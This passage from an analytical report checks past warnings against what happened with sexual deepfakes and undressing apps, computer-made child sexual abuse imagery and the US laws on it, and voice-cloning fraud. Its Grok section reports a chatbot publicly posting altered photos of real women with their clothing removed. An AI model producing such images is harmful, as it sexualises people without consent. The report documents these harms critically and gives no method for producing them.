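South Korea's crisis of August 2024 was much larger. Sexual deepfakes, many of them traded in Telegram groups organised by school, affected more than 500 schools, and over 80% of the suspects police identified were minors. These figures cover face-swapped pictures and videos as well as the output of undressing apps, so they are better evidence of when the wider abuse spread than of when the apps did. They are still the first official evidence that the abuse was common among pupils across a whole country. Two months later, the OECD's *Telegram AI Bots Misused for Creating Deepfake Nudes* (2024) listed reports that Telegram's undressing bots had millions of users.

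### Grok

Until 2025 the suppliers were mostly obscure. That year Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's large AI company xAI, joined them. Grok answers questions publicly on Musk's social network X. Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos* (2026) reports that in May 2025 journalists found it altering photographs of women to remove clothing and posting the results publicly, after which it began refusing such requests. At the end of the year X added a tool that let users have the AI edit any photograph on the site, and the practice returned on a much larger scale. Waite's *Grok* (2026) reports that Grok was altering thousands of pictures an hour by 8 January 2026. Many were pictures that young women had posted on X themselves.

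In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, an opinion piece, the campaigner Sherman (2026) puts the number of people sexualised without consent at 3.5 million. The news article linked as the source for this figure is about 3 million sexual deepfakes in 11 days, which is a count of images. One woman's photograph can be the source of dozens of images, so the number of people could be much lower.

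The 3 million is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It classified a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million pictures that Grok had posted and scaled up the result. This is a sound way to estimate how many were sexualised, and the resulting rate of about 11,000 an hour is in line with what Waite reported. But the group did not sample the requests behind the pictures, so it could not establish how many began as a photograph of a real person who had not agreed to the edit. Many showed people in bikinis or underwear and would not count as fake nudes. Even if only a tenth of the 3 million were non-consensual edits of real people, Grok would have produced nearly three times as many in 11 days as the Telegram channels displayed after a year.

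### App stores in late 2026

Apple and Google both ban undressing apps from their stores. In October 2026, Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* tested how well the bans work for children. The researchers set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two with each company, and turned on parental controls for one of each pair. They searched for a fixed list of terms, downloaded the first 15 results for each and tried the apps on pictures of computer-generated women. Across the four accounts they found 135 apps that could produce sexual fakes. Parental controls did not keep these apps out, partly because both stores rely on developers' descriptions of their own apps when setting age ratings. Apps that the stores later removed kept working on the test phones.

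According to the research firm AppMagic, people had downloaded these 135 apps 5.5 billion times, or roughly two downloads for every three people alive, and the apps had earned $3.9 billion. Those totals include all uses of the apps, so they are not a count of abuse. The search list included ordinary terms for photo and video editing, which would have turned up general-purpose programs that most people use for holiday pictures.

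An earlier investigation in 2026 shows how much the totals depend on which apps are listed. It found 38 apps with 483 million downloads, an average of about 13 million each, while the apps on the October list average about 41 million. A few very popular general-purpose apps could account for the difference without any change in the amount of abuse. Sherman also wrongly describes the $3.9 billion as money that Apple and Google made, when it is the apps' revenue.

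In November an investigation by Wired and the research group AI Forensics found more than 400 linked apps and websites. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) explains that the apps posed as language tutors, workout coaches or editors for pet photographs, and that a remote server controlled which users saw the hidden deepfake function. Apple replied that the apps had complied with its rules when reviewed and that the developers changed them afterwards. The investigation is good evidence of organised supply, but it again gives no figure for victims. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the harm as well documented but reports little systematic data on how common or severe it is. The ten-country survey that asked people about intimate images of themselves is a better guide to how common the harm is than any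 download total, though it also covers face swaps.

### The warnings against the record

The lead times below are measured to DeepNude's launch on 23 June 2019 and to August 2024, when the Korean crisis provided official evidence of spread.

| Warning | Harm | Victims | Means | Time | Lead to first case | Lead to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Cerciusx in The Philadelphia Inquirer, January 2019 | Yes | Yes: private people | Partly: many photographs, skilled makers | No date | 5 months | 5 years 7 months |
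| Bowden in Vice, June 2019 | Yes | Largely: "anyone" | Yes: no real nude needed | "Now" | None | 5 years 2 months |
| Slashdot posters, June 2019 | Partly | Hardly discussed | Largely: copies, new programs, an angry ex | No date | None | 5 years 2 months |
| Ajder and colleagues, October 2020 | Yes: shaming, extortion | Yes, including some minors | Partly: one photograph and a phone, but no pupils | No date | None | 3 years 10 months |

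The five-year figures overstate the lead of the 2019 warnings. If the spread is dated to July 2020, when Sensity's count ended, Bowden was 13 months ahead and the Inquirer's interviewees a year and a half. Still, anyone who took the warnings seriously had three or four years to prepare before the first widely reported school cases. The warnings were weakest on supply. Forecasters correctly expected pirated copies and amateur imitations, but none predicted that an undressing tool would appear inside a major social network or pass review in the two largest app stores.

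### Why forecasters missed the classmates

People were slow to foresee that private individuals would be victims because many believed, like the makers of the Obama video, that a convincing fake needed a lot of material of its target. The policy analyst Tim Hwang still thought so in 2020. That is true of software that has to learn a face well enough to animate it, but an undressing app invents only the body, and viewers cannot check whether the body is accurate. Even after DeepNude, the detection researcher Siwei Lyu thought, in IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, that the danger would come when deepfakes moved from faces to animating whole bodies in video.

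The failure to foresee classmates as perpetrators is harder to explain, because evidence existed from January 2018, when a forum user described collecting a classmate's pictures. But forum users were anonymous, so reporters could not know how many were teenagers. Adults also seemed the likelier users, since DeepNude cost $50 without the large watermark and ran on a desktop computer. The Telegram bot removed both obstacles within three weeks of DeepNude's launch, but few people outside its channels knew about it for another fifteen months.

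Those who did look closely drew the wrong conclusion about who was using the apps. Ajder and colleagues found pictures of girls who appeared to be under age and inferred that some users were making "pedophilic content", which implies adult strangers. The pictures in the channel would have looked the same if a schoolboy had used a photograph of a girl in his class.

Dodge worked with victims of domestic abuse, and Bowden with women whose former partners had published their pictures, so both also thought of abusive men. The warning that "everybody is a potential target" covered a girl of thirteen, but it gave her head teacher no particular reason to act. Schools had dealt for years with pupils who passed round real nude pictures of classmates. A teacher who had handled such a case might well have guessed what would happen once pupils no longer needed a real picture, but neither the Inquirer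 nor Vice quoted a teacher.

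## Computer-made images of child sexual abuse

Many of the pupils in the school cases were under eighteen, so laws against images of child sexual abuse can also cover the fakes their classmates made. In 1996 the US Congress found that computers could produce pictures of abuse that an ordinary viewer would take for photographs, and it banned them. The Supreme Court struck down the ban on wholly artificial pictures in 2002, and about twenty years later offenders began making them in large numbers.

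### What Congress found in 1996

Until 1996 federal law covered only pictures made by abusing a real child, and prosecutors had to prove that each picture showed one. In September 1995 Senator Orrin Hatch introduced a bill to change this. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1995* (1996), lists 13 findings. Congress drew them from its hearings and enacted them with the law, according to the Justice Department's later petition to the Supreme Court, *Reno v. Free Speech Coalition*. President Clinton signed the law on 30 September 1996.

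The fifth finding was that new imaging technology made it possible to produce sexual pictures of apparent children that were "virtually indistinguishable" from unretouched photographs. The sixth was that offenders could use it to disguise pictures of real abuse so that nobody could identify the people in them, make pictures to suit their own tastes, or alter innocent photographs of children. Congress also found that a fake showing a recognisable child could haunt that child for years. The Act therefore banned any sexual picture that "is, or appears to be" of a minor, and any that a seller advertised as showing a minor.

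Kevin Di Gregory, a Justice Department official, told the committee in June 1996 that offenders had long doctored pictures, but that careful inspection had always exposed the fakes. Di Gregory said an offender would soon need only "an inexpensive computer, readily available software, and a photograph of a neighbor's child". This fairly describes an undressing app such as DeepNude, which appeared 23 years later.

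Some of the findings described things that had already happened. A Canadian court had convicted a man who used a computer to turn ordinary pictures of children from books and catalogues into sexual ones, and postal inspectors said that a home computer and a $50 image editor were enough. The evidence was much weaker for pictures with no real child in them. The committee pointed to *Jurassic Park*, *Twister* and *Independence Day*, but what Hollywood studios could do was not evidence that one person could do the same at home.

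In a 1993 case the defendant had argued that software could make an adult in a photograph look like a child, so the government had to prove that every picture showed a real child. Prosecutors won by producing some of the magazines that the pictures came from. Di Gregory expected this defence to grow stronger as software improved and new pictures no longer had printed originals. The committee added that if artificial pictures flooded the trade, offenders would be less likely to be convicted, and the abuse of real children to make pictures might increase.

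The most precise forecasts in the committee's report were about the courts. Frederick Schauer, a Harvard specialist in First Amendment free-speech law, testified that the Supreme Court had already held that sexual pictures made without a real child were protected unless they were obscene. Senator Joe Biden supported the bill but feared that courts would reject it, and persuaded the committee to add a separate section covering only altered pictures of a recognisable child. Senator Russ Feingold, one of two members who voted against the bill, wrote that the courts would probably strike it down. Both senators identified the clause that courts would object to and the reason, and the Supreme Court struck down that clause on those grounds less than six years later.

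### What the Supreme Court held in 2002

Four federal appeals courts upheld the Act, but the Ninth Circuit rejected its main provisions, according to *The PROTECT Act of 2003* (2003), the Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the law that replaced those provisions. The challengers included a trade association for the adult-film industry, the publisher of a book on nudism and a painter of nudes. The Supreme Court agreed with the Ninth Circuit on 16 April 2002, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*.

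In 1982 the Court had allowed states to ban sexual pictures of children without proving them obscene, because making such pictures harms the children in them. The majority in *Ashcroft* held that this reason did not apply to pictures made without real children. The words "appears to be" also covered films in which adults play teenagers, such as *Traffic* and *American Beauty*.

The government had argued that real and artificial pictures circulate in one market, so tolerating artificial pictures would sustain the trade in real ones. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, found this implausible. He reasoned that if artificial pictures were identical to illegal ones, they would drive the illegal ones from the market, because few producers would risk prosecution for abusing a child when a computer-made picture would do.

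Two other justices paid more attention to how the technology might develop. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result, but because the government had shown only that defendants claimed their images were computer-made, not that any had escaped conviction that way. Thomas wrote that if technology later did let guilty people escape, Congress might be justified in banning some artificial images too.

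In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002, text from the Sandra Day O'Connor Institute), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would have kept the ban on wholly artificial pictures. She conceded that the defence that pictures were computer-made might never have succeeded. But she called the government's concern reasonable "given the rapid pace of advances in computer-graphics technology", and cited the computer-animated film *Final Fantasy*, released the year before. She wrote that Congress did not have to wait for the harm to occur. Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Scalia joined this part of the opinion.

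Thomas considered the law premature, but the majority struck it down mainly because no child is harmed in making an artificial picture. That reason does not depend on the state of computers, so it would apply equally to the software of 2026.

### The PROTECT Act of 2003

Immediately after the ruling, defendants began to claim that their pictures might be artificial. Prosecutors across the country told the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which helps to identify victims, that they would drop cases unless it could name the children. One court acquitted a defendant on one set of pictures, and others let defendants withdraw guilty pleas. Yet the committee believed that nearly all the pictures in circulation showed real children. The U.S. House of Representatives (2002) wrote, in a finding attached to an earlier version of the bill, that "the mere prospect" of the technology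 threatened to create reasonable doubt in every case.

Di Gregory's warning about trials came true about two decades before the technology arrived, because the Court's ruling had made it matter whether a picture was artificial. Schauer had warned in 1996 that an unconstitutional law could cast doubt on sound parts of the existing law while the courts dealt with it, and something close to this happened.

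In 2003 the committee was much more careful about timing than it had been in 1996. It was certain that computers would one day make lifelike pictures of children, but making a wholly artificial picture still took too much time, money and expertise, and the committee expected this to remain so "for the foreseeable future". Disguising a picture of a real child was already cheap. The 1996 findings had not distinguished between the two techniques, so Congress described wholly artificial pictures as already possible, although its own experts considered them impractical seven years later.

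The committee also rejected Kennedy's market argument. It described the pictures as a by-product of abuse, not the main reason for it, so it saw no evidence that cheap artificial pictures would reduce the abuse or its recording. Congress's findings in the *PROTECT Act*, which became law on 30 April 2003, closely follow the committee's.

The new Act covers computer images that an ordinary person would take for a real minor. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that nobody used a real child to make the images. In *Child Pornography Produced Without an Actual Child*, a study for Congress, Cohen (2003) concluded that a ban with such a defence was the only kind *Ashcroft* explicitly left open. The Act also created an offence for obscene pictures, and the defence does not apply to that offence.

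### Arrival and the warnings of 2023

These pictures appeared after image generators, programs that make pictures from written descriptions, became available to the public in 2022. In June 2023 Thorn, an American organisation that develops technology against child sexual abuse, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on internet misuse, jointly warned that offenders were already using such programs. Realistic artificial pictures made up less than 1% of the files in the offender communities that Thorn sampled, but their share was growing.

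The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed, began monitoring AI in early 2023 and published its first report on the subject that October. In a second report, in July 2024, it warned that AI-made material would soon grow rapidly in scale and realism. The foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls its earlier forecasts "an established and deeply concerning reality", and the foundation's later counts support this.

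The first documented case of an entirely artificial picture therefore dates from early 2023 or some months before. Altered photographs of real children came earlier, and probably include some of the pictures made by the Telegram bot.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The foundation's analysts examine material that the public reports or that they find themselves, and decide whether each item breaks British law. A report usually concerns one web page, which may contain many pictures. The main AI figures cover realistic pictures and videos, and the foundation counts drawings and cartoons separately.

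| Period | Reports with realistic AI material | AI-made still pictures | AI-made videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 193 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | about 4,500 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | not given | 6,310 | not given |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come mostly from the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, which gives 15,036 pictures and videos for the two years, 8,029 of them for 2025. Subtracting the 2025 total and the 2024 videos from the two-year total leaves about 7,000 still pictures for 2024.

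In October 2026 bdnews24.com reported, in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026), that the amount of AI-made material had already passed the 2025 total. This is true of still pictures, which numbered 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*) and 6,310 in the first half of 2026. But 2025 was a low year for still pictures, and 6,310 is below the total for 2024. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year will end with about 12,600, roughly 80% above 2024.

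The rise in videos from 13 to 3,443 is the most striking change, although a percentage increase from a base of 13 means little. The foundation links the rise to the release of several freely available video generators in 2025. Its analysts also believe that some offenders moved from still pictures to video, which would explain the fall in pictures that year, but they do not record whether offenders switched. All the counts depend partly on where the analysts look and what the public reports, so they are better evidence that the material is common than of how fast it is growing.

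The statistics probably also miss some AI-made material. The foundation's chief executive, Kerry Smith, writes that analysts can often recognise a picture as artificial only because they know the child in it and know the scene never happened. If they don't know the child, they might well count a realistic fake as a photograph.

Report Remove, a British service that children use to have sexual pictures of themselves blocked online, is a better guide to the number of children directly affected. By early October 2026, it had received more reports of faked or manipulated pictures that year than in all of 2025.

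### Was the 1996 forecast a success?

The table shows lead times to early 2023 and to the end of 2024, the first year with a full count from the foundation.

| Warning | What the forecaster expected | When | Lead to first case | Lead to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Gregory and the Senate committee, 1996 | Realistic fakes from a home computer and one photograph | "Soon", or already possible | Over 26 years | 28 years |
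| O'Connor, April 2002 | Doubt about whether any picture is real | No date | Nearly 21 years | 22 years 8 months |
| Senate committee, February 2003 | Cheap artificial pictures that do not reduce abuse | Not in the foreseeable future | 20 years | 21 years 10 months |
| Thorn and Stanford, June 2023 | Growth from a very small share | Already under way | None | 1 year 6 months |
| Internet Watch Foundation, October 2023 | Better and more widespread fakes | Already under way | None | 1 year 2 months |

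Di Gregory and the committee were right about the harm, including that recognisable children would be among the victims, and surprisingly accurate about the means. They were badly wrong about the timing. For their forecast to fall within the 30% margin that Kott and Perconti cite, "soon" would have to mean at least twenty years. The 2003 committee did better, because "the foreseeable future" lasted two decades, though that committee also gave no date.

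Because of the long lead time, prosecutors still did not have to wait for a new law, unlike victims of face-swapped pornography, who often did. The challengers in *Ashcroft* did not contest the ban on altered pictures of a recognisable child, the clause that Biden had pushed for. The United States therefore had a federal law against turning real children's photographs into sexual fakes for 23 years before DeepNude, although it covers a plain nude only if a court finds the picture lascivious. The ban on wholly artificial pictures was also in place, in its 2003 form, when the image generators arrived.

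The law did not prevent the harm, however. Congress banned making, trading or keeping the pictures, but neither the 1996 nor the 2003 Act required anything of the companies that would later build image generators. In October 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation was still asking for binding rules requiring companies to build systems that cannot produce such material. A legislator in 1996 could hardly have written those rules, since nobody knew what kind of software would make the images.

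### Did artificial pictures drive out real ones?

Kennedy's argument implies that real pictures should become rarer as realistic artificial ones become common. So far, the foundation's confirmed reports of every kind have instead risen by 7%, from 291,730 in 2024 to 312,030 in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Only 491 of the 2025 reports, fewer than one in 600, contained realistic AI material. The AI share was larger among videos, but about 95% of the 63,682 criminal videos counted for 2025 in the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* were not identified as AI-made.

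Unrecognised AI images are unlikely to account for the increase. To explain all of it, analysts would have to have missed about forty AI reports for every one they recognised. A more serious weakness in the total is that reports record where a picture was found, not when it was made. Old pictures of abuse circulate for years, so the total could rise even while offenders were making fewer new ones. A proper test would need a count of newly made pictures of real children, which the foundation's totals do not separate from old ones.

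Kennedy's prediction also assumed that artificial pictures would be legal, so a producer who switched to them would avoid prosecution. But realistic AI-made pictures are illegal in Britain, and the PROTECT Act restored much of the risk of prosecution in the United States a year after the ruling. Artificial pictures can also involve real victims, because offenders often make them from pictures of children who have already been abused.

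The exact substitute the Court described, one both legal and harmless, has therefore never existed. Even so, the 2003 committee seems to have understood the trade better than the Court did. If the pictures are mostly a by-product of abuse, as the committee found, an offender with access to a child has little reason to stop just because a computer can make similar ones.

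## Fraud with cloned voices

Congress anticipated computer-made pictures of abuse more than two decades early, and the first public warnings about copied voices came nearly as early. The crime itself, however, was old. In a grandparent scam, a caller pretends to be a grandchild who needs cash at once, and for years callers needed only confidence and a poor phone connection. Voice cloning could improve such frauds, so a useful forecast had to include whose voices criminals would copy, what the copies would cost them and who would believe them.

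### Warnings from 1999 to 2017

On 1 February 1999 William Arkin reported in the Washington Post that George Papcun, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, could imitate the voice of General Carl Steiner, a former head of US Special Operations Command, from a ten-minute recording. In the fake recording, Steiner announced the overthrow of the US government. Steiner liked it so much that he asked for a copy. Papcun's team also faked a recording of General Colin Powell saying that his captors were treating him well. The ACLU of Massachusetts quotes Arkin's article at length in *Technology to spoof human voices has been around for over fifteen years*.

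Arkin was writing about war. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Pentagon planners discussed faking a video of Saddam Hussein crying or in a sexually compromising situation. They dropped the idea after fights over jurisdiction, doubts about the technology and objections from Arab allies. Speech engineers were by then thinking about impostors, and in March 1999 *An experimental study of speaker verification sensitivity to computer voice-altered imposters* (Pellom and Hansen, 1999) tested systems that check a speaker's identity. About fifteen years later the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil-liberties group, asked how customers could be sure that nobody would spoof their voices to get into their bank accounts. Both worries were about fooling a machine, whereas the documented frauds fooled people.

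The New York Times' *Software Is Called Capable of Copying Any Human Voice* (2001) gave the first clear description of the fraud that cloned voices were later used for. AT&T Labs was about to sell Natural Voices, a program that could make a recorded voice speak new sentences. The article asked whether such voices might eventually trick people into thinking they were getting calls "from people they know". Scientists said the technology was not yet good enough for fraud. The program also cost thousands of dollars, and the person being copied had to read aloud in a studio for 10 to 40 hours, so nobody could copy a voice without its owner noticing.

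Programmers and enthusiasts picked up the story quickly. mindpixel's *Text to Speech Software Copies Any Human Voice* drew 299 comments on Slashdot. A week after the report, Gaylor (2001), in *Software Called Capable of Copying Any Human Voice*, forwarded a summary to the Extropians, a mailing list for technological optimists, with a joke about having a digital signature device installed on the larynx. The summary kept the question about fake calls but omitted the scientists' view that fraud was not yet feasible.

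No product caused similar alarm for another fifteen years, until Adobe demonstrated VoCo, an editing program, in 2016 on a recording of the comedian Keegan-Michael Key. Radiolab recounts that the presenter, Zeyu Jin, replaced two words by typing "three times", then played back Key's voice saying he had kissed fellow comedian Jordan Peele three times. In April 2017 Lyrebird, a Montreal start-up, announced that it could copy a voice from one minute of speech. According to Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*, the company itself warned on its website that people could use the software to tamper with court evidence or impersonate someone.

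The security expert Bruce Schneier responded within days. In *Forging Voice*, a post of 4 May, Schneier (2017) called recorded forgeries an obvious risk and predicted that the larger one would be a caller who could imitate, live, "someone the victim knows". The worry was not new, as a link Schneier added a week later led to an item on the topic from 2003. Schneier also wrote that Lyrebird needed "a large amount of sample inputs", although the company claimed that a minute was enough. The error matters because anyone who believed it would have expected only people with many recordings of their voice to be at risk.

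Nitesh Saxena, a computer scientist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, had a better idea of how little an attacker needed. His group had built a system that needed three to five minutes of the victim's speech, which an attacker could take from YouTube. The attacker talked into a microphone and the software made them sound like the victim. Saxena told The Guardian in 2017 that someone could leave "fake voice messages posing as someone's mum".

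### How much recording a copy needed

To make Natural Voices, engineers cut the studio recordings into tiny fragments of sound and sorted them into databases. For each new sentence, the program looked up the matching fragments and joined them. It could only use sounds the speaker had made, so a natural result took many hours of recorded speech.

VoCo also reused pieces of a real recording, but it first had a robotic artificial voice read the edited sentence to find the right rhythm and emphasis for the new word. Princeton University's *Technology edits voices like text* explains that VoCo then looked for pieces of the real voice that matched the robotic version and joined smoothly.

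Lyrebird used a neural network that had already learned from hours of other people's speech how letters and words sound. "Different voices share a lot of information," Lyrebird's co-founder Alexandre de Brébisson told Scientific American. The network therefore needed only a short sample of a new voice to learn what was distinctive about it.

The figures for 2020 in the table below come from *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* (Bateman, 2020), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank.

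| Year | System | Recording needed of the person copied | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Papcun's voice morphing | 10 minutes | One government laboratory |
| 2001 | AT&T Natural Voices | 10 to 40 hours in a studio | Firms with thousands of dollars to spend |
| 2017 | Saxena's group | 3 to 5 minutes, for instance from YouTube | Researchers |
| 2017 | Lyrebird | 1 minute, with an audible buzz | Software developers, once on sale |
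| 2020 | A leading commercial seller | 5 minutes for a convincing copy, 1 minute for a passable one | Paying customers |
| 2020 | Other algorithms | 3 seconds for a very crude copy | People with some technical skill |

Most experts who tried to judge when fraud would become possible went by how real the voices sounded, which was a poor guide. The fake Steiner voice sounded "amazingly like him" in 1999, but no known fraud followed for twenty years. In 2017 Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, noted that Lyrebird's voices buzzed and never took a breath, and he thought convincing live copies were still a few years away. The first documented fraud came less than two years later. By December 2017, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Forging Voices and Faces*, listeners found speech from a Google system as natural as recordings of people, but fake calls from relatives didn't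 become a familiar story until 2023.

Realism matters less on the telephone because the victim has little chance to listen closely. Bateman expected many people to blame flaws in the voice on a bad connection, or to be too upset or hurried to notice them.

The length of the sample needed and the price of the software were more informative. The sample length determines whom a criminal can copy, as the amount of footage needed did for face swaps. Hours of speech were easiest to find for chief executives, whose earnings calls and conference talks are public. Once a minute or less was enough, a voicemail greeting or a social media clip might do, so criminals could copy almost anyone's relatives. The price determines how much a criminal must steal to make the copy worthwhile. A single fraudulent company transfer can cover the price of expensive software, but the money stolen from a frightened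 grandmother usually can't.

Someone who followed these two numbers in 2017 could have predicted that fraud would hit companies first and families later, though not in which years. Neither number is enough alone, because in 1999 Papcun needed only ten minutes of speech, but hardly anyone else had the software. This pattern is easier to see now that the order of events is known.

### The British energy firm

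The case most writers treat as the first happened in March 2019. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from a man he believed to be his boss at the German parent company. The caller asked him to send €220,000 ($243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he did. Nixon Peabody's *Deepfake of CEO's voice used to steal thousands in U.K. cybercrime* (2019), a law firm's summary, adds that the money quickly moved from Hungary to Mexico and elsewhere. The caller then asked for two more payments, which the executive did not complete because the requests made him suspicious.

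Nobody has publicly verified that the caller used software. The account comes from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, which would not name either company. Its fraud expert, Rüdiger Kirsch, said the executive had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. That is not evidence of software, because skilled impersonators were already copying voices without AI, as Bateman points out. By November 2019 investigators had not identified any suspects.

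Early accounts qualified the claim that the caller had used AI. PaymentsJournal's *It Happened AI Deep Fake Mimicked a CEO's Voice and Stole €220,000* reported that the caller "appears to have used" it, and Bateman wrote that criminals "apparently" had. Five years after the call, the Government of Western Australia's *Case Study* (2024) called it a "sophisticated deepfake audio attack" without qualification, although no new evidence seems to have come out in between.

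Other cases may have come before the one in March 2019, which is only the earliest with a known month. In July 2019 the security company Symantec said it had seen three successful attacks in which a fake chief executive phoned a senior financial officer to ask for an urgent transfer. Axios' *The coming deepfakes threat to businesses* (2019) reported that the thieves took millions of dollars from each company and had trained their software on hours of the executives' speech. But Symantec did not name the companies, and it sells protection against this kind of crime. *Fake voices 'help cyber-crooks steal cash'* described the recordings only as "seemingly" deepfaked.

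### Families, and a video call

The date of the first family case is even less certain. When Bateman wrote in July 2020, some victims already believed criminals had cloned a relative's voice, but nobody had verified their reports. The calls became widely known in 2023, when American families described hearing a child or grandchild beg for money in an emergency. Most of these accounts have the same gap in evidence as the energy firm's. People also cloned politicians' voices, in a recording released before Slovakia's 2023 election and in a robocall that imitated President Biden in January 2024.

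The largest well-known loss involved faked faces as well as voices. In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering company Arup paid out about $25 million after joining a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues.

Bateman had described almost exactly this crime three and a half years earlier. He wrote that a more ambitious payment fraud scheme could use deepfakes in live video calls, where poor picture quality would hide the flaws. He did not say when this would happen or how much a company might lose.

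### What the FBI counts

The newest official figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the centre received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses reported that year.

These figures are rough because a complaint counts as "AI related" if it contains a reference to AI. The total therefore includes victims who only suspected a fake and leaves out those who never realised they had met one. It covers chat messages and written scripts as well as voices and videos. The centre's breakdown by type of crime accounts for only about 13,500 of the complaints and $799 million of the losses. The FBI had not tracked AI in earlier years, so the figures cannot be used to measure growth.

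The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates the true loss to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both this figure and the federation's estimate for all online crime are about seven times the FBI's, so the $6.3 billion seems to be the FBI's complaint data multiplied by a constant rather than a separate measurement.

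Fake emergencies involving relatives account for surprisingly little of the money lost. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams in 2025, according to the FBI, though its wording doesn't make clear whether this covers only calls with cloned voices or all such calls. Companies reported $30 million in AI-related losses to business email compromise, the FBI's name for frauds that trick a firm into making a payment, and Arup lost nearly as much in a single case.

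### Bateman's ten scenarios

In February 2020 the Carnegie Endowment brought together more than thirty experts from banks, technology companies and regulators, who disagreed sharply about how serious the financial threat was. Bateman responded by writing ten scenarios. In each, he described an existing crime, considered how fake media might make it more effective, and asked whether criminals would find the change worth the trouble. The table compares the first five with the FBI's 2025 complaints.

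| Scenario | Bateman's judgement in 2020 | AI-related share of 2025 complaints | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity theft | A tool for sophisticated criminals, unlikely to replace data theft | 460 of 31,675 | Right so far |
| 2. Impostor scams | Fake relatives rarer than mass scams; fake leaders would strike some victims as odd | Government impersonation: 260 of 32,424 | Right about relatives, too doubtful about leaders |
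| 3. Extortion with sexual fakes | Easy to imagine on a large scale, but a major shift unlikely | 1,764 of 89,129, for extortion of every kind | Probably right |
| 4. Payment fraud | Already happening on a small scale; live video possible | 135 of 24,768 | Right, including the video call |
| 5. Moving share prices with faked events or endorsements | Could work, especially against small companies | 4,356 of 72,984, for investment fraud of every kind | Partly right: fake endorsements are common, but criminals mostly use them to lure savers |

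Bateman thought some victims would be suspicious of a call from a governor or a president, and that criminals did better by posing as minor officials. Eftsure, a company that sells payment security, describes a case in its blog post *7 Deepfake Attacks Examples* in which criminals posed as Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked leading business people for help in freeing journalists held in the Middle East. At least one victim sent €1 million to an account in Hong Kong after being told that the Bank of Italy would pay it back. Crosetto later explained that the criminals had chosen people who might pay out of patriotism if a minister asked, so the unusual request was part of what persuaded them.

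The other five scenarios were large numbers of fake accounts that move a share price, rumours that start a bank run, a forged event that causes a sudden market crash, faked remarks by central bankers, and machine-written letters to regulators. Complaints from individual victims cannot be used to test these predictions. Bateman judged that none of them would seriously threaten a healthy economy, and so far none has. In a shorter article that August, Bateman (2020) called deepfakes "far from the biggest" threat of financial deception, which fits their small share of reported losses in 2025.

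Investment fraud made up $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures, but Bateman's report hardly covers it. Criminals invite people to join investment clubs, win their confidence with AI-written conversations, and show them fake videos in which celebrities or company chiefs recommend the scheme. The closest match in Bateman's report is the fifth scenario, where a celebrity appears to endorse a product, but the aim there is to raise a company's share price rather than to steal people's savings.

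He also missed fraud in job interviews. The FBI describes applicants whose lip movements don't match the voice, or who cough without visibly moving. They usually aim to get into an employer's computer network. Victims reported almost $13 million in losses to AI-related employment scams.

### The warnings against the record

The table applies the four questions and gives lead times to March 2019, when the energy firm lost its money, and to December 2025, the end of the first year with FBI figures. The second date is a late and imprecise marker of the spread of cloned-voice frauds, because no official body has counted them separately.

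| Warning | Harm | Victims | Means | Time | Lead to first case | Lead to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkin, February 1999 | No: deception in war | No | Partly: a short recording, but a government laboratory | No date | 20 years 1 month | 26 years 10 months |
| The New York Times, July 2001 | Yes: fake calls | Yes: people who know the speaker | No: studio sessions and costly software | "Eventually" | 17 years 8 months | 24 years 5 months |
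| Schneier, May 2017 | Yes: live impersonation by telephone | Yes: people who know the speaker | Partly: overstated the recording needed | No date | 1 year 10 months | 8 years 7 months |
| Saxena in The Guardian, 2017 | Largely: fake messages, but no mention of money | Yes: families | Yes: a few minutes from YouTube | No date | Under 2 years | About 8 years |
| Bateman, July 2020 | Yes | Yes: companies and families | Yes: little recording, cheap software | No date | None: 1 year 4 months after | 5 years 5 months |

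The article with the twenty-year lead was about something else. Lyrebird's caution about assumed identities came at almost the same time as Schneier's post. Saxena's warning was the most useful of the early ones, because it identified the right victims and described realistically what an attacker needed. Bateman's was the most complete, but he wrote it after the first cases. None of the five warnings gave a date, so nobody could have planned around them.

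### From companies to families

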